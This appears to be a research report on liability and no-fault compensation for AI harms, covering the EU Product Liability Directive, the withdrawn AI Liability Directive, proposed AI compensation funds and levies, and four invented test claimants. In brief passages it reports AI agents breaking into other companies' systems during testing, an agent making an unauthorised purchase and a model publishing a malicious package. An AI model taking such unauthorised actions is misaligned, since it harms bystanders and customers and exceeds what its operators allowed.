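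The main exception is the development risk defence, under which a company avoids liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not just to the company, could not have revealed the defect. The defence matters for live deployment because a developer could cite OpenAI's view that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The reach of the defence will depend largely on how broadly a court describes the defect. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to stop taking his heart medicine. No test could have predicted that exact answer, but developers know that chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice. Germany's highest civil court decided a similar question under the old directive in 1995, after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. It rejected the defence because the danger of such flaws was already known, even if the maker couldn't have found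 the flaw in that particular bottle. On that approach, the defence would protect AI developers only when nobody had anticipated that kind of failure.

The date that matters is also unclear. The article refers to the state of knowledge when the product was released "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. One passage of the introduction says the same, but another mentions only the period of control, which lasts as long as the company can update the software. If courts looked at the whole period of control, a developer would lose the defence once the first reports of harm revealed the problem. Someone injured in the first month might get nothing, while someone injured in the same way a year later could win.

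Countries can remove the defence. Finland has long excluded it and will continue to, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A government could also abolish it for a specific category such as chatbots, if it can justify the change on grounds like public health. It would first have to notify the European Commission and wait up to six months. This would be a simpler way to protect early users than a new EU law, but it would help only people in that country.

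### Three years, ten years and 25 years

A claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company she can hold liable. If an unknown company's AI agent damaged her computer, the period would not start until she could identify the company. The same rule would have helped Dr Cloer, who lost her US vaccine claim although she filed it the year after learning of a suspected link to the vaccine.

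A repose period also bars claims brought more than ten years after the product reached the market, or more than 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for the person to sue within ten. Lord Phillips's figures for asbestos imply at least 35 years between exposure and diagnosis, so even the longer period would exclude many people with mesothelioma. Depression or psychosis after using a chatbot would normally appear much sooner.

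A software update restarts the repose period only if it is a "substantial modification". Safety law may define that term for a type of product. If it does not, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. Changes an AI system makes to itself through continuous learning can also count.

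| Event | Ten-year period ends | 25-year period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 2027 | March 2037 | March 2052 |
| Update to fix errors, May 2031 | March 2037 | March 2052 |
| Unforeseen new companion feature that increases the risk, June 2034 | June 2044 | June 2059 |

If the company had described the companion feature in its 2027 risk assessment, the 2034 update might not restart the liability period. The deadline for a student injured in 2038 could then have passed before the injury, unless safety law treated the change as substantial for some other reason. A company could therefore shorten the time it is liable by listing many planned features in its first risk assessment.

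The same rules determine which products the new directive covers. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a cutoff that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set one day earlier than the original text. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, which have no 25-year period and left it unclear whether software counted as a product. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT reached the EU market in 2022 and that later updates did not make it a new product. If a court agreed, the old rules would apply and the ten-year period would end in 2032. Claimants would argue that each new model is a new product.

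### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. As of August 2026, only three of the 27 had finished, according to Reed Smith.

| Progress in August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
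| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the furthest along in the second group and expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law, so if Spain misses the deadline, someone injured there in January 2027 may have to rely on the old rules. Spanish courts would have to interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they could, and the injured person might be able to sue the state for any loss still uncompensated.

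National laws may also differ. Reed Smith found that drafts in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". That would help claimants, but the directive generally bars countries from being more generous than its text, so companies may challenge the wording in court.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

People whose losses the product liability directive does not cover must sue under national law, where they usually have to prove fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. The Commission argued that when a careless act causes damage through an AI system, the injured person may find it impossible to prove the connection.

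Suppose recruitment software, which is generally high-risk under the AI Act, automatically rejects a nurse, and she suspects that it marks down foreign qualifications. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, she could have asked the developer for its records and, if it refused, asked a court to order disclosure before deciding whether to sue. If she had sued and the developer had ignored a court order to disclose them, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached the duty the records concerned.

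If she had proved that the developer breached the AI Act's rules on training data, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the rejection, as long as this was reasonably likely. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her a loss that national law compensates. The developer could have rebutted the presumption by showing, for example, that the software rejected everyone without a particular licence.

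The proposal would have done less for families suing over chatbots. Most chatbots are not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied to them. The presumption would have helped families link a company's carelessness to what its chatbot wrote, but the hardest step in the suicide cases is proving that the chatbot's words led to the death. The proposal's introduction also excluded damage from a human decision if the AI only gave information or advice. That might have ruled out the Dutch parents' claims, because staff checked the applications that the model scored as risky.

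In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Euronews (2025). This came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. American pressure may have played a part, but the proposal was already in trouble, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Parliament was also divided, and its consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's history of the bill, *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. That December Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge the decision in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

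Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because the directive would have let countries adopt rules more favourable to claimants. But without it, countries have no common minimum.

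The hacking incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In a debate on 22 October, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a "big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development, the stage at which the AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc.

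The Commission told members that national governments had been reluctant, and that the AI Act and the product liability directive already covered parts of the problem. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports this defence and an earlier interview in which Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines punish companies without compensating victims. Benifei is right, and the Commission had made the same point about the AI Act in its 2022 proposal.

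Some of the pressure comes from outside the left. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, has called for liability requirements as part of an international inspection system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. A July 2025 European Parliament study went further, concluding that neither directive was sufficient and recommending strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission had considered strict liability in 2022 but postponed it, partly because the AI products that might justify it were not yet widely available.

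None of these rules would guarantee that a company can pay. The product liability directive doesn't require companies to insure themselves, so a European user with a claim against Character.AI would still have to compete with its other creditors if it became insolvent. When a liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, countries may compensate its victims through a fund, preferably without public money, but the directive doesn't require them to create one.

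## Proposals for an AI compensation fund

No country appears to run a compensation fund for people injured by AI. Proposals so far come mostly from legal scholars and policy researchers, and several borrow from the US vaccine injury programme. Most are no-fault schemes, but they differ over who pays, which injuries count and whether the injured person can still sue.

### Driverless cars and medical AI

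*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2019) sets out the most detailed plan, a fund for people injured by driverless cars. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, would run the fund, and a sales tax on each car, shared by buyer and seller, would finance it. An injured person would submit a simple form with medical records and receive an offer, which they would have to reject before they could sue. Accepting the offer would end their claim against the car's maker, but not against anyone else who helped cause the crash. Ordinary car insurance, not the fund, would cover property damage.

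Pearl also estimated the tax at about $2 billion a year, or $270 per car if 7.4 million were sold annually. She assumed that driverless cars would prevent 94% of crashes and that the remaining ones would cost $1.4 million per fatal crash and $7,000 per injury. But she mistakenly halved the number of remaining crashes and injuries. For example, 6% of the 35,000 fatal crashes she started from is 2,100, and she used 1,050. The corrected cost is just under $4 billion, or about $530 per car. The true cost would be higher still, because her $7,000 figure covers only mild and moderate injuries. Even $1,000 would be a small part of a car's price. However, the method needs a count of injuries, and nobody has one for chatbots.

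Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, proposed a similar fund for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They suggest charging each maker by the miles its cars drive, which tracks risk better than sales do because a taxi covers far more road than a private car. They would exclude makers that deliberately break safety standards, but then someone hit by such a car would lose the quick payment because of the maker's misconduct. The fund could avoid this by paying the victim and then recovering the money from the maker. Haykel points out that the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund already works that way.

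Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, starts from the theory that tort law exists so that people can hold those who wronged them to account. A patient injured by a diagnostic tool therefore has no claim if nobody breached a duty to her, however badly she is hurt. Sie accepts that this is harsh, and would pay her through a no-fault programme modelled on the one for vaccine injuries. The programme would still have to decide what harm the tool caused. If software missed a tumour, for example, the programme would have to decide how much worse the delay made a patient who was already ill. That question is often the hardest part of a lawsuit over a late diagnosis.

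### Supervised tests, surprises and disasters

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product on real people under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2015, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide them for AI. Tran (2025) compared five sandboxes in *Who Foots the Bill?* and found that companies generally stay liable for harm, while Utah's rules expressly protect the state from claims. Relaxed rules also make lawsuits harder to win, because claimants often prove carelessness by showing that a company broke a rule, and in a sandbox the regulator may have suspended that rule.

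Tran proposes that the state compensate people harmed in sandbox tests without requiring proof of fault or a defect. Tran argues that the state helps to create the risk because it designs the test, sets its limits and promotes it as a public benefit. Tran adds that the scheme would spare small companies, particularly in poorer countries, from costs they can't afford. It would run alongside strict liability, although *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) later left open whether it should supplement lawsuits or replace them. Most live deployment happens outside any sandbox, and the scheme would not have covered the Raine family or the organisations that AI agents hacked in 2026.

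*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the schemes that repay bank customers when a bank fails. They would compensate people whose lawsuits would have little chance because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because the case would be too complex or expensive. Each sector would have its own scheme, run by an existing regulator, and AI companies would have to contribute in advance.

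The foreseeability test gives a company facing a lawsuit an incentive to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, since winning that argument would defeat the claim and shift the cost to a fund that its competitors help to finance. The claimant could also end up with nothing if the court found the harm unforeseeable but the fund found it foreseeable. Paying the claimant first, and letting the fund and the company argue about foreseeability afterwards, would solve both problems.

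Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes government insurance for AI disasters too large for any private insurer. Developers of the largest models would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover their liability if a disaster followed. Because Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research, compensation for victims would depend on what the Treasury could pay at the time. Trout acknowledges that no government could pay after a catastrophe that ended humanity.

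Harm that crosses borders is also difficult to compensate. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear power, where treaties arrange payment in layers. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance covers at least the first €700 million of damage, the country where the reactor stands adds at least €500 million, and the member countries together add at least €300 million. These treaties make the reactor's operator responsible for all the damage, but AI has no such obvious operator. If a company in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the two countries could easily disagree about who should pay. They might not even agree on what counts as an AI incident. For this reason, Tran stops short of designing an institution.

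Haykel would start a no-fault scheme with a small pilot. It might cover unauthorised payments by AI agents above a minimum amount, with compensation set by a fixed schedule. The $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator spent on eggs without permission would probably fall below the minimum.

| Proposal | Who pays in | Who may claim, and what they must show | What they receive | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
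| Pearl | Car makers and buyers | People injured in a crash involving a fully driverless car | Economic losses, perhaps with a capped sum for pain and suffering | Ends on accepting an award |
| Totaro and Raso | Makers that join, perhaps with federal money | People injured by driverless vehicles. The effect of their own fault is undecided | Undecided | Ends for people who use the fund |
| Sie | Undecided, though the vaccine model suggests a charge on the products | Patients injured by medical AI, without proof of fault | Payment on the vaccine programme's model | Remains if someone breached a duty |
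| Tran, sandboxes | The state | People harmed by a system from a sandbox, without proof of fault or defect | Left to each country | Remains in one paper, undecided in the other |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies, by sector and risk | People whose lawsuit is hopeless or too costly | Undecided, perhaps only for large losses | Ends on accepting an award |
| Trout | Developers of the largest models | Disaster victims, who must show that a model caused the harm | Damages, which the government covers | Remains, against the developer only |
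| Tran, cross-border | Insurers, then states, then groups of states | Victims in any member country | Damages up to the limit of each layer | Claims go through a single channel |
| Haykel | AI companies | People with a listed harm from an AI agent | Amounts on a schedule | May remain for severe harm |

Politicians have recently proposed several AI levies, but most would spend the money on purposes other than compensation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an "AI Horizon Fund" from the US senator Mark Kelly, which technology companies would finance to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Another bill would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public investment fund. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, wants a levy on AI companies in Europe to support the cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO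 calls for AI cultural levy*. A draft South African policy is closer to the designs above because it included an "AI Insurance Superfund" to compensate people harmed by AI, according to the website Claw Times.

### The argument from public testing

A developer that releases an AI system while still learning how it behaves learns from what goes wrong. Later users get a safer product and the company a better one, while the person injured along the way bears the loss. The moral case for a fund is that those who benefit should cover that loss, and that the injured person should not have to sue for the money, because a lawsuit would require evidence about behaviour that the developer had not yet studied.

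Some countries already apply this principle to medical research, though US federal law does not require researchers to compensate injured volunteers. German law requires the sponsor of a drug trial to insure the participants, and the insurance pays even if nobody was at fault. Participants sign a consent form accepting the risk, yet the insurance still covers them if they are injured. Someone who clicked past a chatbot's terms of service gave much weaker consent, and so has at least as good a claim to compensation.

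But this argument could also apply to cars and ladders, whose makers learn from early failures too, and nobody proposes a fund for their first buyers. Supporters need a reason to single out AI. The best one is that developers release their systems to hundreds of millions of people even though they say tests can't anticipate how those systems will behave. That reason weakens as a system becomes better understood, so a fund might cover each new model only for its first few years.

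Nuclear fallout came from a government, which paid compensation with public money, but most AI comes from private companies. Tran (2026) warns that state-backed payment would leave the public with the losses and the companies with the profits, and notes that scholars who favour no-fault payment rarely want the state to finance all of it. This difference matters more for deciding who should pay than for deciding whether anyone should. It supports a levy on the industry, with public money reserved for cases in which a government ran the test or used the system itself.

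The second difference is choice. Nobody in Cedar City chose the fallout, whereas an adult who uses a chatbot to draft letters chose to do so, benefits from it and can stop. That weakens the adult's claim. It does not weaken the claim of Suzanne Adams's estate, since she had no ChatGPT account, or the claims of people whose computers ran the malicious package that Claude published. Children and employees who have to use a tool at work fall somewhere between. Haykel suggests shielding developers from lawsuits by customers who chose an audited product, but not from lawsuits by bystanders. A fund could similarly cover bystanders first.

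Governments recommend vaccines, and many require them for school, partly because each vaccinated person protects others. A state that asks people to take a risk for their neighbours has a special obligation to those harmed as a result. No government makes its citizens use a chatbot, so this argument for a fund mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. The argument that those who profit should pay still applies. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance an international fund for the victims of tanker spills, and that fund doesn't depend on governments having told people to use oil.

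The moral argument for an industry-financed fund is strongest for bystanders, children and people whom an employer or government exposed to the system, and weakest for adults who lose money using a tool they knew was unreliable.

### Would a fund make developers careless?

A fund that pays for a developer's mistakes might make the developer less careful, as insurance can. Tran (2025) replies that deterrence and compensation are separate aims, so another rule can keep companies careful while the fund pays victims. This works only if the other rule exists, and regulators often waive fines in sandboxes, as Tran notes. If the state also paid the victims and lawsuits ended, a careless company would lose only its reputation.

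Pearl would require carmakers to share safety data and fix the faults NHTSA finds to get the fund's protection. This depends on NHTSA being able to find the faults, and Pearl reports that the agency has struggled to keep up with driverless cars. Experience with no-fault car insurance, which 12 US states use, doesn't settle how a fund would affect safety, because economists disagree about whether no-fault insurance led to more deaths.

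For diffuse harm, however, replacing lawsuits with a fund would do little to weaken deterrence, because a company whose product less than doubles a risk usually owes nothing in court. A levy that rose with the harm would cost that company more than it pays now.

A risk-rated levy charges each company according to the claims the fund pays to people harmed by its product. Suppose companies A and B have 100 million users each, and in one year the fund pays $5 million to people harmed by A's product and $45 million to people harmed by B's. A flat charge of 25 cents per user takes $25 million from each company. B could buy a $15 million safeguard that would halve its claims and save the fund $22.5 million. Under the flat charge, the two companies share that saving, so B gains only $11.25 million and doesn't buy the safeguard. Under a risk-rated levy that charges each company for its own claims,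 B gains the whole $22.5 million, so it buys the safeguard.

Basing a company's charge on its past claims has drawbacks. A new company has no record, and the charge rises only after people are hurt. A company that searches its logs and reports the harm it finds would pay more than one that doesn't look. The fund could correct for this by charging a higher rate for harm that somebody else discovers. If the fund presumes that the product caused the harm, a product that attracts people who are already ill would look more dangerous than it is.

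Charging by activity, as Totaro and Raso propose, is simpler but ignores how carefully each company works. Trout gives the example of US nuclear plants, which once paid the government an indemnity fee based on their maximum power output. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

Trout would instead set the fee from experts' estimates, collected using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question, such as how likely a model of a certain size is to cause a particular disaster, and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If experts expect 10% of the group to answer "one in 1,000" and 20% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. This favours honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so each person's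 real view is the one whose popularity the group is most likely to underestimate.

Developers would still gain by understating the risk. To counter this, Trout would exclude a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee, make sure that most respondents were independent, and fine companies that colluded. The method can make experts say what they believe, but their beliefs about disasters that have never happened may all be wrong.

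### Which injuries to list

Haykel writes that a no-fault scheme need only check that a harm occurred and falls within a listed category. That is enough for Pearl's fund, because the cause is clear when a car crash breaks a pedestrian's leg, but not for depression after months of conversation with a chatbot, where the cause is also in doubt.

A list of harms could begin with events that logs can usually confirm, such as an unauthorised payment, an intrusion by an AI agent or a wrong dose from a medical device, rather than with illnesses. If companies reported incidents to the government, as Haykel suggests, the reports would provide data for adding further harms. However, the list would at first leave out the people with the most serious chatbot injuries, just as the US pandemic programme still has no table for COVID-19 vaccines.

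Since 1974, New Zealand's public accident scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of who or what caused them, so a claimant hurt by a robot doesn't have to prove that the robot was defective. But the scheme generally covers mental injury only when it follows a physical injury, certain crimes or a traumatic event at work. A person whose breakdown followed conversations with a chatbot would probably get nothing.

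Fraud committed with an unidentified AI tool needs a different rule. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by an unidentified vehicle, and in Germany insurers contribute to it according to their share of the vehicles on the road. Makers of voice-cloning tools could finance a similar fund for victims who can't tell which tool a thief used. The fund would have to determine whether the voice was cloned, which may be impossible without a recording of the call.

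### Protection for developers

Critics can fairly say that some of these funds are partly meant to help companies. Totaro and Raso present the fear of lawsuits as an obstacle to driverless cars, and Sie says that liability should not deter developers of medical AI. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also change the test for carelessness. Under a well-known formula, a company is careless if the probability of harm multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of preventing it:

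P × L > B

Under the usual test, a company is negligent if the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L, exceeds the cost of preventing it, B. One proposal would add the social value of AI innovation, U, to the cost of prevention, so that a company is negligent only if P × L > B + U. Suppose a failure has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and an $80,000 precaution would prevent it. The expected harm is $100,000, so a company that skips the precaution is negligent. If a court adds $50,000 for social value, the company is no longer negligent, and the victim must turn to the fund. The company has already earned much of that value from its customers, so counting it again as a defence seems too generous.

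Under Pearl's plan, as in the vaccine programme, claimants learn what they would receive before they give up their right to sue. Those who refuse the money could bring an ordinary lawsuit, whereas people who leave the vaccine programme can't sue over a vaccine's design. Someone with hospital bills may still accept too little. In Britain, more than 4,200 subpostmasters took a fixed sum while the government was refusing to pay for legal advice, so an AI fund should pay for claimants' legal advice before they accept an offer.

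A lawsuit can also uncover what a company knew, as the subpostmasters' case did with the faults in Horizon. A fund that settles claims privately would lose that benefit unless it published the data it collected. A fund should also require developers to join. Under Pearl's plan, people harmed by the product of a maker that stays out can only sue. Haykel warns that the safest companies might stay out of a voluntary fund to avoid paying for riskier competitors, leaving the fund with the riskiest companies and too little money.

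### What a levy would raise

The figures in this part are illustrations, not forecasts. According to Fortune, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year in late November. If Anthropic repeated its third quarter for a full year, the two companies would together take in $118 billion a year. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. The table assumes that a fifth of the money goes on staff, lawyers and the cost of refusing claims.

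| Illustrative levy | Raised per year | Left for awards | Awards of $50,000 | Awards of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $1.18 billion | $944 million | 18,880 | 3,776 |
| $1 a year for each of OpenAI's weekly users | $1.2 billion | $960 million | 19,200 | 3,840 |
| 10 cents a year for each of those users | $120 million | $96 million | 1,920 | 384 |
| 1% of Character.AI's revenue in its best month, over a year | $636,000 | $509,000 | 10 | 2 |

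A 1% levy on just two companies would raise about nine times as much as the US vaccine tax did in 2025. The last row shows the weakness of charging by revenue. Character.AI was the defendant in some of the most serious lawsuits, but its levy would have covered only two large awards a year. A charge of $1 for each of its 21 million American accounts would have taken about a third of its highest annual revenue. Either charge, collected in advance, would at least have left some money for victims when the company went bankrupt. Developers that give their models away would pay nothing under a revenue levy, and a per-user charge could not be calculated because nobody can count their users.

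Whether the money would be enough depends mainly on what the fund presumes about causation. Suppose again that ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 2%, causing 1,440 deaths a year on top of the 72,000 expected without it. Awards of $250,000 to those 1,440 families would cost $360 million, and with running costs the levy would take about 0.9% of OpenAI's revenue. But nobody could tell which families those were. If the fund presumed that ChatGPT had caused all 73,440 deaths, it would owe $18.4 billion, and the levy would take about 46% of revenue.

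The fund could instead divide the $360 million among all 73,440 families, but each would receive only about $4,900. A better way to handle the many doubtful claims is to presume that the system caused a death only when the transcript shows it encouraged self-harm shortly beforehand. The fund would still pay for some deaths that would have happened anyway, but the company's bill would stay in proportion to what its system did.

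A levy of this size could not pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage. An AI attack on infrastructure could do more, according to Lawfare, a US legal publication. At 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, a fund would need more than a century to collect $125 billion. Lawfare's article discusses a different remedy, shared residual liability, under which the other leading developers would pay whatever the responsible company could not. This would give competitors a reason to watch one another, but it would also make careful companies pay for a reckless one. Even together, OpenAI and Anthropic earn less than $125 billion a year, so taxpayers would probably end up paying for much of a disaster on that scale. A fee like Trout's would at least charge developers in advance for that public backing.

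## Four AI injury claims tested under each set of rules

The four invented claimants below have each suffered a kind of harm that ordinary lawsuits often fail to compensate. All four cases begin in 2027 and involve systems that reached the market that year, so the new EU rules would apply to them. The test applies each set of rules as if it were the law where the claimant lives.

### The claimants

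The teenager is 15 and has been skipping meals for a few months when she starts talking to a companion chatbot in January 2027. Its replies praise her for fasting and suggest calorie limits. Her doctor notices rapid weight loss in March, and a hospital diagnoses anorexia in June. On 31 August her mother finds the conversations, saves a copy and stops her using the app. She files a claim in mid-August 2030, just under three years later.

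The small firm has six staff and keeps its orders and accounts on one server. On 1 March 2027, an AI agent that a developer is testing breaks in and wrecks the server, which costs the firm $40,000. The firm blames ordinary criminals until 1 October, when the developer finds the intrusion in its old test logs and tells the firm. The firm files its claim in December.

A pensioner gets a call from a scammer using a clone of her grandson's voice and transfers $15,000 for what she believes is his bail. Nobody recorded the call, the police never find the caller, and any of four voice-cloning tools could have produced the voice.

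The illustrator draws book covers. Her commissions fall by 40% as publishers turn to image generators.

### Who gets paid

The place-and-illness rule copies the US radiation scheme, with an account on a listed chatbot in place of an address in a listed county. The probability rule is the nuclear workers' test, under which a claimant wins if the upper 99% limit on the probability of causation is at least 50%. The workers' scheme covers only illness, but here the test applies to any loss, to show its effect in isolation. The injury table contains three events that logs can usually confirm (unauthorised payments by agents, intrusions by agents and wrong doses from medical devices) and uses the vaccine programme's filing deadline.

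| Rules | Teenager | Small firm | Pensioner | Illustrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and illness | Paid, if anorexia is on the list and eight months' use is enough | Refused: no illness | Refused: no illness | Refused: no illness |
| Probability | Paid: 60% at the upper limit | Paid: the logs identify the agent | Refused: 25% for each possible tool | Paid: 63% |
| Injury table | Refused: not on the table, and five months late | Paid: intrusions are on the table | Refused: she made the transfer herself | Refused: not on the table |
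| Pandemic programme | Refused: two years late | Refused: no physical injury | Refused: no physical injury, unknown product | Refused: no physical injury |
| EU directive | Probably paid | Refused: only individuals can claim | Refused: purely financial loss | Refused: purely financial loss |
| ARCH Act | Refused, unless at least 499 other people also fell ill | Refused: damage far below $1 billion | Refused: no harm of a listed kind | Refused: no harm of a listed kind |

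The pensioner loses under every set of rules. The pandemic programme and the ARCH Act would pay none of the four.

### The teenager's deadlines

| Rules | Her last chance to file |
|---|---|
| Pandemic programme | August 2028, a year after she last used the app |
| Injury table | March 2030, three years after the first sign that she was getting worse |
| EU directive | 31 August 2030, three years after the family found the conversations |
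| ARCH Act | August 2033, six years after the discovery |
| Probability | No deadline in the nuclear workers' scheme |
| Place and illness | Whatever closing date the legislature sets |

The EU and the injury table both set three-year deadlines, but the periods start from different events, so she meets the EU deadline and misses the table's. A court could still decide that she should have connected the chatbot with her illness in June 2027, when the hospital diagnosed it. Her EU claim would then be two months late, unless her country pauses the period for children, as some do.

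The meals she skipped in 2026 would defeat the presumption under the vaccine programme's rules, because they were symptoms that came before the exposure. Officials running a place-and-illness scheme might check only the date of diagnosis, and would then find that her illness began after she opened her account. But they would refuse her if they copied the one-year minimum that applies to most people who lived near the US nuclear tests.

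Under the probability rule, her result depends on how little researchers know. Suppose studies find that heavy use of such chatbots raises the rate of hospital treatment for eating disorders by 30%, and that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Her probability of causation is 23%, but the upper limit is much higher:

0.3 × 2^2.33 = 1.51, and 1.51 ÷ 2.51 = 60%

She is paid. If better studies later confirm the 30% but reduce the factor to 1.5, a new claimant with the same case gets nothing. Being more generous to early claimants suits live deployment, because the first people to use a system face risks that nobody has measured.

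To win under the EU directive, she must base her claim on the app's design, because EU law doesn't treat information as a product. If a court finds the app defective because it had no safeguard against giving a child fasting advice, it presumes that the defect caused her anorexia to worsen, since that harm is typically consistent with such a defect. The company would point to the meals she had already skipped, which show that she was vulnerable but not that she would have needed hospital treatment anyway.

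The ARCH Act counts "substantial physical injury or illness" to 500 or more people over 12 months, according to the Future of Life Institute's text. The developer's lawyer could argue that "physical" applies to both nouns and excludes mental illness, although anorexia does severe physical damage. Even if the count reached 500, the claimant would have to prove that she was one of the people counted.

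### The firm's lost server

The firm has the best evidence of the four claimants, but four sets of rules exclude it because of who it is or what it lost. Under the pandemic rules, it would be worse off than with no scheme at all. That programme pays only for serious physical injuries and deaths, but the legal immunity that comes with it also blocks lawsuits over damaged property and interrupted business.

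Under the EU directive, a self-employed designer could claim for a wrecked computer if it also held family photographs. The developer could still argue that it had never put a test agent on the market.

The ARCH Act's threshold would be met only if about 25,000 firms suffered the same loss within a year. Below that threshold, the firm could still sue for negligence.

### Tracing a voice or a picture

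In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. The security company Pindrop analysed a recording and matched it to tools from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Investigators can sometimes trace a cloned voice this way, but they need a recording and samples from the right tool.

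Some developers, such as Google with its SynthID system, make tracing easier by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. But a detector finds only the signal it was built for, telephone lines can degrade that signal, and a thief can choose an open model that doesn't add a watermark. If the thief ran that model on his own computer, no company would have an account record either.

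Tracing the tool would help the pensioner most under the probability rule, where it could raise one company's share from 25% to nearly 100%. It would not help her under the EU directive, which excludes purely financial losses like hers. The ARCH Act covers only models that can work across at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, so a tool that only clones voices probably falls outside it.

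The illustrator's commissions fell by 40%. Suppose commissions for medical illustrators, whose clients can't yet rely on image generators, fell by 15% over the same period. AI then probably explains 25 of the 40 points, or 63%, so she passes the probability test without any allowance for uncertainty. But the same test would have compensated portrait painters for the arrival of photography, and societies don't normally compensate people for losing customers to a cheaper rival. Anyone extending a probability rule beyond illness would first have to decide which losses deserve compensation. She may have a better grievance if a developer trained its model on her pictures without permission, but that would be a copyright claim, which doesn't depend on her lost commissions.

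### What developers keep

The teenager's claim is only as good as her mother's copy of the conversations. Many parents would delete the account in alarm. The table shows what would remain when she filed if her app followed the rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* or Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Record | How long the company keeps it | In August 2030 |
|---|---|---|
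| ChatGPT conversation that the user leaves saved | Until the user deletes it | Available |
| ChatGPT or Claude conversation that the user deletes | Normally up to 30 days | Gone since September 2027 |
| Claude conversation that safety software flags for breaking the usage rules | Up to 2 years | Gone since August 2029 |
| Safety score for that conversation | Up to 7 years | Possibly available until 2034 |
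| Claude conversation used for training, with the user's permission and without identifying details | Up to 5 years | Possibly available, but hard to link to her |

The score that marked a conversation as dangerous could therefore outlast the conversation by five years. OpenAI says its support staff can't restore a deleted chat.

Character.AI stores every chat, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company expects to complete its sale around 31 December 2026, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. After that, teenagers may have no way to get their chats.

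Records of agents can disappear faster. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), when another company's software uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI removes the inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, and it never logs them for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. The small firm was lucky that the developer was running the agent. If a customer had been running it, the developer's copy could have disappeared by the end of March, six months before anyone told the firm.

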